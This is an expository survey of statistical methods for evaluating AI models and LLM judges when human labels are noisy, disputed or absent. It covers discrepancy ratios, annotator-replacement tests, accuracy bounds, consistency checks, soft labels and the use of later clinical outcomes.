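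The choice of reference standard can affect which AI looks best. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* reports that Lunit performed best when laboratory tests defined the disease, while CAD4TB performed best when radiologists did. The researchers suggest that CAD4TB may be better at detecting old, healed tuberculosis, which radiologists can see but cultures usually do not confirm. A latent class model built mainly from X-ray readings would probably favour CAD4TB for the same reason.

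One reply is that ordinary scoring has the same problem in a worse form. Scoring an AI against one clinician defines the condition as that clinician's opinion and counts the clinician's mistakes against the AI. A latent class model at least allows for the clinician being wrong. Evaluators can also choose raters who rely on different kinds of evidence, so that the condition is the most likely reason for them to agree. They can also check the results against outside facts, as Keter and colleagues did when they rejected a prevalence of 18.6%.

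This is a good reply when the panel includes tests as different as a culture, an X-ray and a blood test, but it is much weaker in psychiatry. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* proposes these models for mental health because the field has no diagnostic standard, but without a standard there is little outside evidence for checking what the hidden class represents. If several clinicians and a language model all read the same interview transcript, the AI's estimated "accuracy" mostly measures how closely it matches the clinicians' shared opinion. The evaluator would learn more from giving some of the patients a separate, more thorough assessment than from using a better statistical model.

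## Testing whether a model matches or exceeds human raters

A latent class model estimates every rater's accuracy, but an evaluator may only need to know whether an AI model could replace one of the raters or is more accurate than they are. Several tests address these narrower questions using only existing human labels. Replacement is easier to test than superiority because it depends on how well the model's labels agree with the raters', and the evaluator can observe both.

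### The discrepancy ratio

A model that disagrees with human raters on 15% of items may be poor or excellent, depending on how often the raters disagree with each other. Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, therefore compare the two. In its simplest form, their measure is

discrepancy ratio = average disagreement between the model and a rater / average disagreement between two raters

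A ratio of 1 means the model differs from the raters as much as they differ from one another. A lower ratio means the model is closer to the raters than they are to each other. Suppose the raters each judge 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and err independently, so that two of them disagree on 18% of items. An equally accurate model has a ratio of 1. A perfect model disagrees with each rater on 10% of items, so its ratio is 0.56.

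For yes-or-no labels, the evaluator can compute the ratio from the number of yes and no votes on each item. If three of five raters say yes, six of the ten pairs of raters disagree, and a model that says yes disagrees with two of the five raters. The ratio therefore works on data sets that include vote counts but not how each rater voted.

*Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a version based on agreement, in which a value above 1 favours the model. It first passes each kappa through a function that squeezes the values together, so even a poor model can score fairly close to 1. If the raters' kappa with each other is 0.5, a model with a kappa of 0.7 scores 1.07, and a model that agrees with them only at chance level still scores 0.80.

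Lovchinsky and colleagues found that, by their measure, their models far exceeded the average expert on two medical imaging tasks and also exceeded the best expert in the data. However, a low ratio shows only that a model is close to the raters, who may be wrong. In the earlier example of raters who all misread the same sarcastic comments, two raters disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 comments. The model that learned their mistake has a ratio of 0.53, while a perfect model has a ratio of 1.06 and would look slightly worse than a typical rater.

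### The alternative annotator test

The discrepancy ratio has no rule for deciding when a model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide one. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the evaluator then follows four steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out rater. (For numerical ratings, use the typical distance from the remaining raters' scores.)
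2. Calculate ρ_f, the proportion of items on which the model fits the remaining raters at least as well as the left-out rater does, and ρ_h, the proportion on which the left-out rater fits at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster than a person.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

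The test statistic in step 3 is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is ρ_h − ρ_f, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that on 100 items the left-out rater fits the others better on 15, the model fits better on 10, and they tie on 75. Then ρ_h is 0.90, ρ_f is 0.85 and s is 0.5. With an ε of 0.2, t is −3.0 and the model wins clearly. With an ε of 0.1, t is −1.0 and it does not win. The same labels can therefore justify replacing an expert (ε = 0.2) but not a crowd worker (ε = 0.1), even though the left-out rater fits better on more items than the model does.

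Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten data sets. At least one model passed on eight of the data sets with plain instructions, and on nine with the best of several prompting methods. In a data set of skin lesion photographs, all the models passed for features involving colour but struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders, so a pass on one kind of judgment is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

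Passing shows that a model is interchangeable with a rater, not that it is better, partly because ε lets a slightly worse model pass, but mainly because the other raters serve as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority label. This judge ties with the left-out rater when they agree. When they disagree, leaving the rater out removes a vote from the rater's label and none from the majority's, so the majority label matches more of the remaining raters. A model that always gives the majority label, including when it is wrong, therefore gets a perfect score, even though a model that corrects the majority's mistakes can lose.

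The test is also too easy when most items have the same label. In a set of machine-written summaries, experts gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. The model Mistral, which also gave mostly top marks, did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models. A program that always gave the top mark would have passed the test. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

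They recommend testing superiority by using true labels in place of the remaining raters and setting ε to zero. Counting how many people a model beats can be more informative than comparing it with their average. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats their average of 60 but outscores only one of them.

### Replacing one label at a time

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same items. Of the 20 data sets studied in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 11 did not meet this requirement. The paper's version of the test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. A model passes if the replacement is very unlikely to have raised disagreement by more than 10%.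 If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

With a standard prompt, 18 recent models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95, although picking the best of several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. In 49 of the 71 passes, swapping in the model's label raised the panel's agreement.

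One data set of everyday photographs had trusted labels, and the average human rater was 94% accurate on it. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test can therefore track accuracy well, at least on a task that people find easy. Omar and colleagues say the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the raters. They also advise against using it when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1.

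### Bounds on true accuracy

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to show, without any true labels, that a model is more accurate than human raters. They calculate the highest average accuracy the raters could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's lowest figure is above the raters' highest, the model must be more accurate than the average rater.

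For K raters, the upper limit is

average true accuracy of the raters ≤ √(mean agreement over all K² pairs)

The K² pairs include each rater paired with themselves, with an agreement of 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose raters i and j are right with probabilities a_i and a_j, and that one being right does not make the other less likely to be right. Then both are right with a probability of at least a_i × a_j.
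2. Two raters always agree when both are right, so their agreement is at least a_i × a_j. This also holds for self-pairs, since 1 is at least a_i².
3. Averaged over all K² pairs, the products a_i × a_j equal the square of the raters' average accuracy. Taking the square root gives the bound.

The model's agreement with the raters' aggregated label, such as their majority vote, is a lower limit on its accuracy. When the majority is right, agreeing with it is the same as being right. Xu and colleagues assume that when the majority is wrong, the model gives the true label at least as often as it gives any particular wrong one. On those items, the model is therefore right at least as often as it repeats the majority's error, so its overall accuracy is at least as high as its agreement.

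Suppose any two of five raters agree on 64% of items. Of the 25 ordered pairs, 20 have an agreement of 0.64, and the five that pair a rater with themselves have an agreement of 1. The mean is 0.712, and the human bound is its square root, 0.844. A model that agrees with the majority on 87% of items passes, before any allowance for sampling error. With the cautious inequality that Xu and colleagues use, 95% confidence in that result would take about 6,700 items, and 1,000 items would give no assurance.

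For a panel this small, simple counting gives a lower upper limit on human accuracy than the square-root bound does, and it doesn't need the assumption in step 1. When two raters give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Raters who disagree on 36% of items therefore have error rates that add up to at least 36%, so their average accuracy is at most 82%. Against that limit, the evaluator would need only about 1,600 items. With a very large panel, the square-root bound approaches 80% and becomes the lower of the two. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses similar reasoning to raise an alarm when no possible answer key would let every expert reach a required accuracy. For example, two experts who disagree on 20% of items cannot both be right on more than 90%.

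### Sentiment and inference

Xu and colleagues applied their bounds to published results on two language tasks. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) task is to classify sentences from film reviews by sentiment, into either two or five classes. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| | SST, two classes | SST, five classes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
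| Test items | 1,821 | 2,210 | 10,000 |
| Raters per item | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Human bound | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.904 |
| Human figure without self-pairs | 0.939 | 0.660 | 0.879 |
| Best model's agreement with the aggregated labels | 0.971 | 0.591 | 0.919 |

The best models passed on two-class sentiment and on SNLI. Xu and colleagues report a confidence of 0.62 for the first result and 0.9999 for the second. But they calculated both confidences from the human figures without self-pairs, and those figures are not true bounds when there are few raters. For example, if one rater is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items. The square root of 0.60 is 0.77, which is below their average accuracy of 0.80.

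With the proper bound, the same calculation gives a confidence of only about 0.71 for SNLI and none for two-class sentiment. The counting argument shows that the raters' average accuracy on SNLI is at most 0.886, which brings the confidence back above 0.999. For two-class sentiment, the counting argument gives a confidence of only about 0.57. The SNLI result therefore has strong statistical support, provided that the assumption about the model is true.

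### When the model learned from the same labels

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers picked the most common colour or shape in each of 100 generated images. The workers' accuracies were positively related, as the human bound requires. On the colour task, the models were right every time the workers' combined label was wrong. On the shape task, the stronger model was right in 89.5% of such cases and the weaker one in 57.9%, which would fit 17 and 11 out of 19 images.

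These models had trained on generated images whose contents were known, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. Models for SST and SNLI usually train on labels from the same kind of crowd worker who labelled the test items, so the assumption is much less safe for them.

If it fails, the method can certify a model that is worse than the average rater. Suppose five raters judge 1,000 yes-or-no items. All five get 800 right, but each of the other 200 contains a subtle sign that only two of them notice.

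| | Value |
|---|---|
| Average rater's true accuracy | 88% |
| Majority vote's true accuracy | 80% |
| Average agreement between two raters | 88% |
| Human bound | 95.1% |
| Agreement with the majority, for a model that has learned to copy it | 100% |
| That model's true accuracy | 80% |

The model passes the test by almost five points, even though it is eight points less accurate than the average rater. Adding more test items would only make this false result look more certain.

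Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions, but a small set may not be enough. If the majority is wrong on a tenth of items, 300 true labels would include only about 30 such items. If the model were right on 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on these items would run from 47% to 83%. For yes-or-no labels, that accuracy needs to be at least 50%, so the check would be inconclusive.

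A valid pass also compares the model only with the average rater. If five raters average at most 84% accuracy, one of them could still be right 99% of the time. The panel as a whole may also be better than the model, since a majority vote can be much more accurate than a typical member. A hospital that already combines five opinions would learn little from knowing that a model beats the average rater.

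### Consistency checks

All of these tests depend on human labels. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for errors without labels by finding answers that contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction does not show which.

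The first experiment tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns does not change who is winning, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 artificial positions. In one game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions made such contradictions three to seven times rarer. A program designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random search.

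Forecasts by language models were far less consistent. The table shows how often two OpenAI models broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
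| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations in the rewording test. Telling GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question cut its violations of the first rule to 2.9%, but its violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

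Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of a contradiction by treating forecasts as betting prices. Contradictory prices let a gambler make a profit whatever happens, and the measure is the largest profit the gambler can guarantee. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, this is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

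which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 give 0.010, whereas 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by the same amount, but an error matters more when a forecast is close to certainty.

The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on events whose outcomes were known. Across the forecasters they tested, results on some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, correlated with accuracy at above 0.9, while other checks were nearly uninformative. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal of accuracy on questions that will take years to resolve. But stronger models tend to be better at both logic and forecasting, so the correlation does not show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts improved on the targeted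 checks, but not on other checks or in accuracy. Training for accuracy may work better, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which training a model on the outcomes of events reduced its contradictions on the same benchmark.

Contradictions remain common in newer models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes them as the norm for language-model forecasters, because researchers put each question to the model separately. For example, a model might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.8-27B gave probabilities to statements and their negations, the sums differed from 1 by 0.293 or 0.122, depending on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models gave probabilities for separate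 cases that add up correctly to an overall probability. The least consistent model did about 4.5 times worse than the most consistent one, and persistent contradictions on an item were a sign that the model was wrong about it.

Finding no contradictions is much weaker evidence about a model's accuracy than finding some. For example, a chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass every check that Fluri and colleagues used on Leela.

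## Scoring when there is no single right answer

Most of the methods so far assume that every item has a true label, but some items have none. Two people can carefully read a joke about a religion, understand their instructions and still disagree about whether the joke is offensive. A majority vote would only record which view is more common on the panel.

These differences partly depend on who the raters are. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of rating a comment as toxic are 1.64 times as high for people who identify as LGBTQ+, other things being equal. In the same study, only half of the participants agreed when Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored comments as 90% likely to be toxic.

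### Separating slips from views

Some disagreement still comes from carelessness, and asking the same person about the same item twice helps measure how much. If someone calls a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Friday, at least one answer differs from that person's usual view. If two people give opposite answers and each repeats their answer a week later, they probably have different views.

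Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, built a correction on this idea. They define a rater's *primary label* as the answer the rater would give most often if asked about an item many times, with no memory of earlier answers. Suppose a rater departs from the primary label with probability p on a yes-or-no question. Two answers from that rater differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

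p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The largest data set was Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million online comments, which includes about 100,000 repeated ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted their own ratings 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of about 18% per rating.

Now take a comment that six of ten raters call toxic. Slips pull the observed split towards 50–50, because the larger group has more people who can slip. If s is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, so

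s = (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

Removing the slips therefore changes a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, and most of the disagreement remains.

The method then compares a model's verdict with each rater's estimated primary label, instead of with one majority label. The table shows how this changed scores on the Jigsaw data. The measure, ROC AUC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

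| | Against majority labels | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| A popular classifier of the time | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| A program that always gives the majority label | 1.000 | 0.734 |

The classifier was an older kind of neural network, but its weaknesses were not the main reason for the fall. The second row shows that even the program that always followed the majority found only 49% of the "toxic" labels, because the other 51% were on comments that most raters considered harmless. The same kind of program was still 99.7% accurate at deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a task with clearer answers.

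The 0.734 is only a rough figure. Gordon and colleagues incorrectly describe it as the highest ROC AUC any classifier could get. ROC AUC rewards ranking, so a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would score higher than a program that answers only yes or no. The estimate also depends on the slip rate. A second way of estimating slips, meant for data without repeated ratings, gave 0.806, and removing no slips gave 0.697.

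The researchers also tested the correction on comments that some people had rated three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. It closed only 27% of the accuracy gap between the uncorrected labels and these better ones.

Repeated ratings can make people seem more or less careful than they are. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which hides slips. Someone who is torn between two answers will look careless, although, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, that person might accept either.

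### Soft labels

A *soft label* keeps the whole distribution of raters' answers, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". The evaluator can measure how far a model's distribution is from the raters'. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which for two categories is the difference between the model's percentage and the raters' percentage for either category. The table shows this distance for the comment that six of ten raters call toxic.

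| Model's answer | Score against the majority label | Distance from the raters | Raters who agree with the resulting verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (100%) | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 60% toxic | 1 | 0.00 | 60% |
| 40% toxic | 0 | 0.20 | 40% |

Majority scoring gives the first two models the same score and marks the third wrong, even though the third model's answer is closer to the raters' distribution than the first model's.

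The last column shows why Gordon and colleagues object to scoring by distance alone. A website has to keep or delete each comment. A model that predicts the 60–40 split perfectly has a distance of zero, but deleting the comment will still displease 40% of people. Distance is the better measure when the percentage itself will be used, for example to send contested comments to a human moderator.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up g × log(g/m) over the possible answers, where g is the raters' share for an answer and m is the model's. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that any rater chose, so it penalizes complete certainty much more heavily than the total variation distance does.

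Ten ratings give only a noisy estimate of the distribution of opinion. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. A random panel of ten would split exactly six to four only 25% of the time, and 17% of the time most of the panel would call the comment harmless. A perfect model that answers 60% would differ from the panel's share by 12 percentage points on average. A model that answers 70% would differ by 14, so the evaluator needs many items to tell the two models apart.

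With a small panel, a wrong answer can even score better than the correct one. If 10% of people find a comment toxic, three random raters will all call it harmless 73% of the time. A model that gives the correct answer of 10% then has an average distance of 0.15 from the panel's percentage, while one that answers 0% has an average distance of 0.10. Squaring the difference for each item before averaging fixes this, because the expected squared difference is smallest for the correct percentage with any number of raters.

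A model's rating of "60% toxic" could mean that 60% of people would object to the comment, or that the model is 60% sure the comment is toxic. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared models' uncertainty with raters' disagreement on a task where raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. For two groups of fairly small language models, the rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.28 on one data set, and −0.01 and 0.13 on another. An evaluator who wants a forecast of people's answers should therefore ask for one explicitly.

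### Uncertain diagnoses

Doctors' disagreements about a diagnosis differ from disputes about offensiveness because a patient has some condition whether or not anyone can identify it. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies the diagnosis of skin conditions from photographs, using experts' ranked lists of possible conditions. It distinguishes uncertainty that more or better raters would reduce from uncertainty that remains because the photograph contains too little information.

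Their method generates many plausible distributions over the possible conditions, based on the experts' answers and how much the evaluator trusts the experts. The model's score on a case is the share of these distributions in which its answer is the most likely condition.

Suppose two experts choose eczema and one chooses psoriasis, and the evaluator has no initial preference between them. Eczema leads in 69% of the plausible distributions. A model that answers "eczema" gets 0.69 points instead of 1, and a model that answers "psoriasis" gets 0.31 instead of 0. If the evaluator trusts each expert ten times as much, the votes count as 20 to 10, and eczema leads in 96% of the distributions.

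Stutz and colleagues found that a large part of the skin data was uncertain in this way and that ordinary scoring severely overestimated the models' performance. Changing the assumed level of trust in the experts moved scores by several percentage points, enough to affect which model looked best. The right level is hard to establish, so they vary it, which gives the evaluator a range of scores.

This method, like the simplest latent class models, assumes that errors are independent. If all three experts mistake the same rash for eczema, a model that correctly identifies it as psoriasis will therefore score close to zero.

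### More items or more raters

Soft labels need several ratings per item, so a fixed budget covers fewer items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this tradeoff in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a statistical model to real ratings and used it to generate answers for humans and for two AI models, one that answered exactly as people did and one with random noise mixed into its answers. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could reliably show which AI model was better, and for the number of raters per item that worked best at that total. These are their results with 30% noise.

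| Ratings of | Scored by majority label | Scored by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. It recommends more items for majority scoring and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. Korn and Welty think capturing that range often takes more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

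The right-hand column is not a recommended design for a real benchmark. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments. That was enough in the simulation because the weaker model had the same proportion of noise on every item, but a real model may handle insults well and fail on sarcasm, and eight comments could easily miss that failure. Each simulated model also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so some of the benefit of adding raters came from averaging the models' own answers, which costs far less than hiring people.

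The total of 1,000 may also be too low. The simulation treated every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items with the same strictness. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings, keeping each person's answers together. On the toxicity data, this raised the number of ratings needed for majority scoring from 500 to 2,500. For several other measures, the number doubled.

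Other research favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that supports the same conclusion for comparisons with two possible answers, given a large enough budget. These findings are compatible with Google's because they concern which system is better overall, as did the earlier comparison of single labels with majority votes, not how opinion divides on each item.

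### When several ratings are defensible

Even a single rater may think that two answers are both reasonable, and a form that allows only one answer hides this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how such forms can mislead an evaluator choosing an AI judge.

Suppose people rate 100 comments and find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for 40 of them. When they have to choose, they answer "not toxic" on those 40. Judge A also answers "not toxic" on those 40 but gets 10 of the 60 clear comments wrong. Judge B gets all 60 clear comments right but answers "toxic" on the other 40.

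| | Agreement with people's single choices | Answers that people consider reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 90% |
| Judge B | 60% | 100% |

The usual score favours judge A, which makes all the real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected through standard validation performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using the raters' full sets of reasonable answers.

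Existing data often lack this information. In a set of online comments that Guerdan and colleagues studied, the ratings did not separate "not toxic" from "hard to say". Assuming that none of the raters who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the raters' decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. Assuming that 40% of them would have accepted it, Claude matched on 42% and Mistral on 100%. (We would expect Mistral's jump from a judge that calls nearly everything toxic.) The choice of judge therefore depended on how many of these raters would also have accepted "toxic", which nobody had asked them.

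In the researchers' simulations, careless errors by raters affected the choice between judges less than forcing a single choice did. Random errors in the human ratings lower every judge's score by a similar amount, whereas a forced choice favors judges that happen to break ties as people do. But one rating per item was still a poor basis for decisions about individual comments, because it led to a different decision from the full population of raters on 30% of items.

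### Should evaluators preserve disagreement or reduce it?

Critics argue that majority labels erase minority views. Suppose 15% of raters belong to a group that a certain phrase insults, and only they find it offensive. The majority label will be "not offensive", and a model that never flags the phrase will score 100%. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) adds that majority labels can be inconsistent. If two sentences contain the same phrase but go to different panels, one may be labelled as hate speech and the other not.

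Soft labels only partly solve the first problem. The model that never flags the phrase would have a distance of 0.15, which is easy to overlook in an average. Scoring the model separately against the group's ratings would show that it disagrees with the group every time.

The opposing view is that much disagreement comes from tired raters and vague instructions, so preserving it preserves mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) accepts each argument for different tasks. If raters disagree about how often a name appears in a document, someone has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, the differences may reflect their experiences and should be kept. For every task, the paper recommends clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot to find out why raters disagree.

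They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one study of television violence, researchers wrote such detailed rules that raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept. Clearer definitions don't always produce agreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech hardly improved agreement.

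Repeated ratings can help settle part of this dispute for a particular data set. Gordon and colleagues used them to estimate and remove slips from ratings of adult content on web pages. Removing the slips raised the accuracy of always giving the majority label only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so slips explained little of the disagreement.

Their ratings of news articles' credibility included no repeats, so they estimated slips from how well a statistical model could predict each rater's answers from patterns across all raters. Removing those slips raised the accuracy from 49.1% to 62.6%, which suggests that carelessness or indecision mattered more in these ratings. But this method is less dependable, and on the adult-content ratings it gave 83.5% instead of 79.5%.

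Neither method detects vague instructions, because a rater who thinks "toxic" includes swearing among friends will answer consistently. To find such cases, an evaluator can clarify the instructions and have new raters judge a sample of the same items. If disagreement on an item disappears, it was probably about the wording, and the evaluator should replace that item's original labels. If it remains among attentive raters who understand the question, a single label would hide a real difference of opinion.

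## Using later outcomes to decide between model and reference

The right answer to some disputed items becomes clearer with time. If a clinician diagnoses recurrent depression and a model diagnoses bipolar disorder, a manic episode two years later would support the model's diagnosis. Personality researchers used the same idea when they tested whether a computer's judgments or people's self-reports better predicted outcomes such as substance use.

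Later outcomes may show that a model adds information the reference lacks, that it ranks people by risk better than the reference does, or that patients do better when doctors use the model. Each claim needs a different comparison, and studies often support only the weakest.

### The fair umpire

*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) considers what to do when a new medical test may be better than the test used to judge it. It proposes deciding between them with a "fair umpire", a third measure that can distinguish people with the disease from people without it and does not favour either test. The umpire doesn't have to be perfect, and could be the later course of the illness, the response to treatment, another test, or exposure to a cause of the disease, such as living with someone who has tuberculosis.

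They advise looking at the cases where the two tests disagree. The other cases affect both tests' scores equally, so they cannot change which test is ahead.

Suppose a model and a clinician each classify 1,000 patients as diseased or healthy. The model alone classifies 80 patients as diseased, and the clinician alone classifies another 40 as diseased. To decide between them, we check which patients are admitted to hospital within five years, which happens to 30% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it.

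| | Flagged only by the model | Diagnosed only by the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 80 | 40 |
| Later admitted | 16 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Estimated share with the disease | (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 60% | (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 20% |
| Estimated number with the disease | 48 | 8 |

The model was right in 80 of the 120 disagreements (48 in the first group and 32 in the second), and the clinician was right in the other 40. Admission is a poor test for the disease, since 70% of people who have it are never admitted, but the evaluator can still use it to tell whether the model or the clinician did better. Without knowing the 30% and 5% admission rates, the evaluator could conclude only that the disease was more common in the first group, which would not prove that the model was more accurate overall.

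Experts who recheck disputed items can be swayed by seeing the model's answer. That answer can't affect a later outcome such as a hospital admission, provided the doctors never saw it. But like a recheck, using later outcomes misses patients whom both the model and the reference misdiagnosed, so it can't give the model's overall accuracy.

### Heart tracings and later heart disease

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and is cheap and routine. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, costs more but can measure the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients to recognise an ejection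 fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone. On another 52,870 patients, the network had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

The researchers then followed patients whose echocardiograms had not shown the disorder. Those the model had flagged later developed it at 4.1 times the rate of those it had not (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* suggests that the model may detect disease before the ejection fraction shows it.

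A less interesting explanation is that some "false positives" were borderline cases. A patient with an ejection fraction of 36% needs only a small decline to fall below the 35% threshold. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 35% of the patients flagged by the model had an ejection fraction below 35%, and 63.4% had one below 50%. These figures imply that about 44% of the false positives already had a mildly or moderately weakened heart. (The review gives this share as 59%, which is inconsistent with its other figures.)

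*Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography Identifies Patients With Normal Ejection Fraction at Risk* (Naser, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removed most of this ambiguity by counting only people with an ejection fraction of at least 50% as false positives. These false positives made up 7% of 100,586 patients. Over a median of 2.7 years, they died at 1.64 times the rate of patients who were negative on both the model and the echocardiogram, after adjustment for age and sex. The adjustment matters because a model that only detected old age from the ECG would also predict deaths.

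Naser and colleagues also found some abnormality on the echocardiograms of 97% of the false positives. This is weaker evidence than the deaths because doctors had sent all the patients for a heart scan, so the figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding one for patients whom both tests cleared.

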